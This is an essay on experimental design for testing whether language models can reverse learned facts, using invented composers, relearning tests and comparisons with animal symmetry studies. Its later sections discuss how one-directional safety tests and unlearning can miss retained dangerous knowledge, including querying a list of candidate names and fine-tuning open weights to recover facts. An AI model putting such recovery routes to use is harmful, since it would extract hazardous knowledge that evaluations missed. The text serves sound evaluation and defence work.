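Suppose a researcher invents 220 composers and 220 pieces, pairs them at random, and trains a model on sentences that always put the composer first. The researcher then asks about each composer in new wordings and keeps 200 facts that the model gets right. Some of those answers may have been lucky, so these facts need another forward test with different wordings. The test of GPT-4 on celebrities and their parents had this problem.

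The researcher then tests the model in reverse, without further training. If the model has to write the composer's name, random guessing would get about one of the 200 questions right, and would get four or more right less than 2% of the time. The researcher also checks whether the model gives the right composer a higher probability than each of three others. On this second test, guessing would get about 50 right, and 61 or more about 5% of the time.

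A weak link could still go unnoticed, which is the main reason for adding a relearning test. The baboons scored 54.1% in their first test block, where chance was 50%. A researcher would need roughly 900 independent two-choice questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

For that test, the researcher randomly divides the facts into two halves of 100. For one half, the model learns the true reverse, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". For the other half, the researcher shuffles the composers so that every piece gets the wrong one. The two halves correspond to the consistent and inconsistent conditions in the baboon experiment, and to Hogan and Zentall's two groups of pigeons.

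The model learns one fact at a time, and the researcher restores its saved weights before the next, so that learning one reversal can't help with another. Only errors in the composer's name count towards the loss. After each update, the researcher compares the probabilities of four names: the true composer, the one assigned by shuffling and two others. The fact counts as learned when the name being taught has 90% of their combined probability. Small updates are best, because if the model learns a fact in only four updates, the number needed has little room to vary.

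The two halves then swap conditions, which gives two results for every fact:

log₂(updates for the mismatched reverse ÷ updates for the true reverse)

A value of 0 means the two took equally long, and +1 means the mismatched reverse took twice as long. If the true reverse takes five updates and the mismatched one eight, the value is 0.68. Without any reverse link, and if there are no ties, the true reverse should be faster for about 100 of the 200 facts, and for 113 or more only about 4% of the time.

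The researcher also adds some one-way facts, like the one about Femp and Glon. The possible results would then mean roughly the following:

| First reverse test | Relearning | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| At chance | Equally fast | No sign of a reverse link |
| At or near chance | True reverses faster | A weak link, as in the baboons |
| Above chance among four names, but almost no correct written answers | True reverses faster | The model favours the right name but can't recall it |
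| Mostly correct in both formats | True reverses faster | A usable reverse link |
| Mostly correct, but one-way facts also reversed | True reverses faster | The names are linked without a direction |

A difference in speed could mean that the old fact helps with the true reverse, hinders the mismatched one, or both. To find out which, the researcher could add pairs of composers and pieces that appeared separately in the model's training but never together, like Myrorak and zoridium in Zhou's control.

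The percentages above treat the 200 facts as independent, but one model learned all of them, so the whole experiment should be repeated with several separately trained models. Random seeds caused a related problem for Zhou, who had planned to treat two models as equivalent if their answers differed by less than 0.03 on a standard measure. Models with the same training history differed by about 0.04 just because they were trained with different seeds.

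### What a failed test means

A model that can't recall A when given B may still easily recall B when given A. This matters when developers test whether a model has knowledge that could help someone cause harm. If a model can't name a dangerous substance from a description, developers can't conclude that it lacks this knowledge, because it might give the same details when asked about the substance by name. Someone with a list of 500 candidate names could find the substance by asking about each one.

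Tests of dangerous knowledge should therefore include questions in both directions, and both multiple-choice questions and questions that require written answers. Evaluators should give the most weight to the answer that reveals the most, because a person trying to misuse the model can choose how to ask. Existing reversal experiments used harmless facts, so it is unknown how much difference this would make in a real safety test.

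Developers who use unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge, need to test each fact in both directions before and after unlearning. If the original text gave a fact in both orders, the model may have stored each direction separately, and removing one could leave the other. Testing only the reverse direction afterward could also mislead, since the model may never have been able to answer those questions.

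A model that answers wrongly in both directions may still have the knowledge. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) looked at facts that a model could no longer give in answer to any test question after learning newer ones. When the model was trained on repeated statements, the original statements kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained from training. The old facts were apparently still there, but most of the model's wrong answers gave the newest fact it had learned.

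Zhou warns that when a model stops answering correctly, this is not evidence of deletion unless the developer also tests for recovery. The relearning test also needs a control, because a model may relearn a deleted fact quickly if it still knows the names and the type of question. Only relearning that is faster than this familiarity explains suggests that part of the fact remains. Even then, faster relearning doesn't mean that an ordinary user can get the fact out of the model. The risk of recovery is greatest for models with downloadable weights, since anyone can train them further.

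When a developer edits a fact in a model, reverse questions can reveal an inconsistency. After changing a company's chief executive from Jones to Smith, the developer should ask which company Smith runs and which company Jones runs. Guo and colleagues showed that editing a fact in one direction can leave the other direction unchanged. But if the model already failed reverse questions before the edit, a failure afterward doesn't show that the edit went wrong.

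### What a passed test means

A correct reverse answer shows only that the model can produce that answer under those conditions. The model may have read the fact in both orders, ruled out the other options, or recalled the forward fact for each candidate. The 200-fact test makes these explanations unlikely because it uses invented facts and requires written answers, but passing it would still not show how far the ability extends.

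A model that reverses facts about composers may have learned in earlier training to do so only for composers. Researchers would need to test new kinds of relation and name before concluding that it has a general rule. Wang and Sun's transformers reversed new facts well when each entity had a single code, but failed completely when the names had two parts. Testing either kind of name alone would have been misleading.

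A pass on the prompt-based problems has similar limits. The nonwords make it unlikely that a model has seen the exact problems before, but a reviewer pointed out that the training text may contain many problems with the same structure, and Raemaekers and colleagues added a warning that the models might be using this overlap. A sensible answer to their analogy problems can also count as wrong. If A is more than B, and B is more than C, the answer scored as correct is that the two relations are the same. But A might be five more than B, and B twenty more than C, so it is defensible to answer that the relations differ.

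### Comparing people, animals and models fairly

The scoring method can create an apparent difference between people and models. Weissweiler and colleagues describe a study by Dentella and colleagues that tested whether language models could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The models did poorly when scored against fixed right and wrong labels. Hu and colleagues then found that the probabilities models gave the sentences correlated strongly with the judgements of the people in the same study. Much of the apparent gap came from asking for a yes or no answer when people's own judgements were a matter of degree.

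Reversal tests could go wrong in the same way. A person who remembers the composer after thinking for ten seconds normally gets full marks, while a model that gives the right name a 30% probability may get none. Researchers should give people and models the same questions and score their answers the same way. They can also compare how far accuracy drops from forward to reverse questions, since a person who goes from 60% to 50% is less affected by the reversal than a model that goes from 95% to 50%.

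Raemaekers and colleagues had no human results for their problems, but adults who took a similar 69-question test scored 80–90% on most relations and about 65% on analogies. In an early version of the paper, they wrote that the models did as well as people or better, but they removed this after reviewers objected that the people and models had taken different tests. Raemaekers and colleagues also caution that a model can give the same answers as a person but reach them differently.

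Weissweiler and colleagues argue more broadly that breaking a strict rule can be humanlike. This matters when testing whether models use language as people do. It matters less to a company that relies on a model to notice that its finance director owns one of its suppliers, because the company needs the model to make that connection even if its own staff would often miss it.

Few people could learn 200 invented composers in one session, so an experiment that compares people and models might use 20 and train both groups to the same forward accuracy. The instructions should not hint that the facts are reversible, since such hints may have inflated earlier human results. If people have time to think back to the sentence they read, the model should have a searchable copy of its training text.

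Animals can't take a test made of sentences, but animals, humans and language models can all do matching-to-sample. Researchers should also run the simple program from Carrillo and colleagues' study on the same test. If the program scores as well as the baboons, the people and the language model, the test can't show that any of them has learned symmetry.
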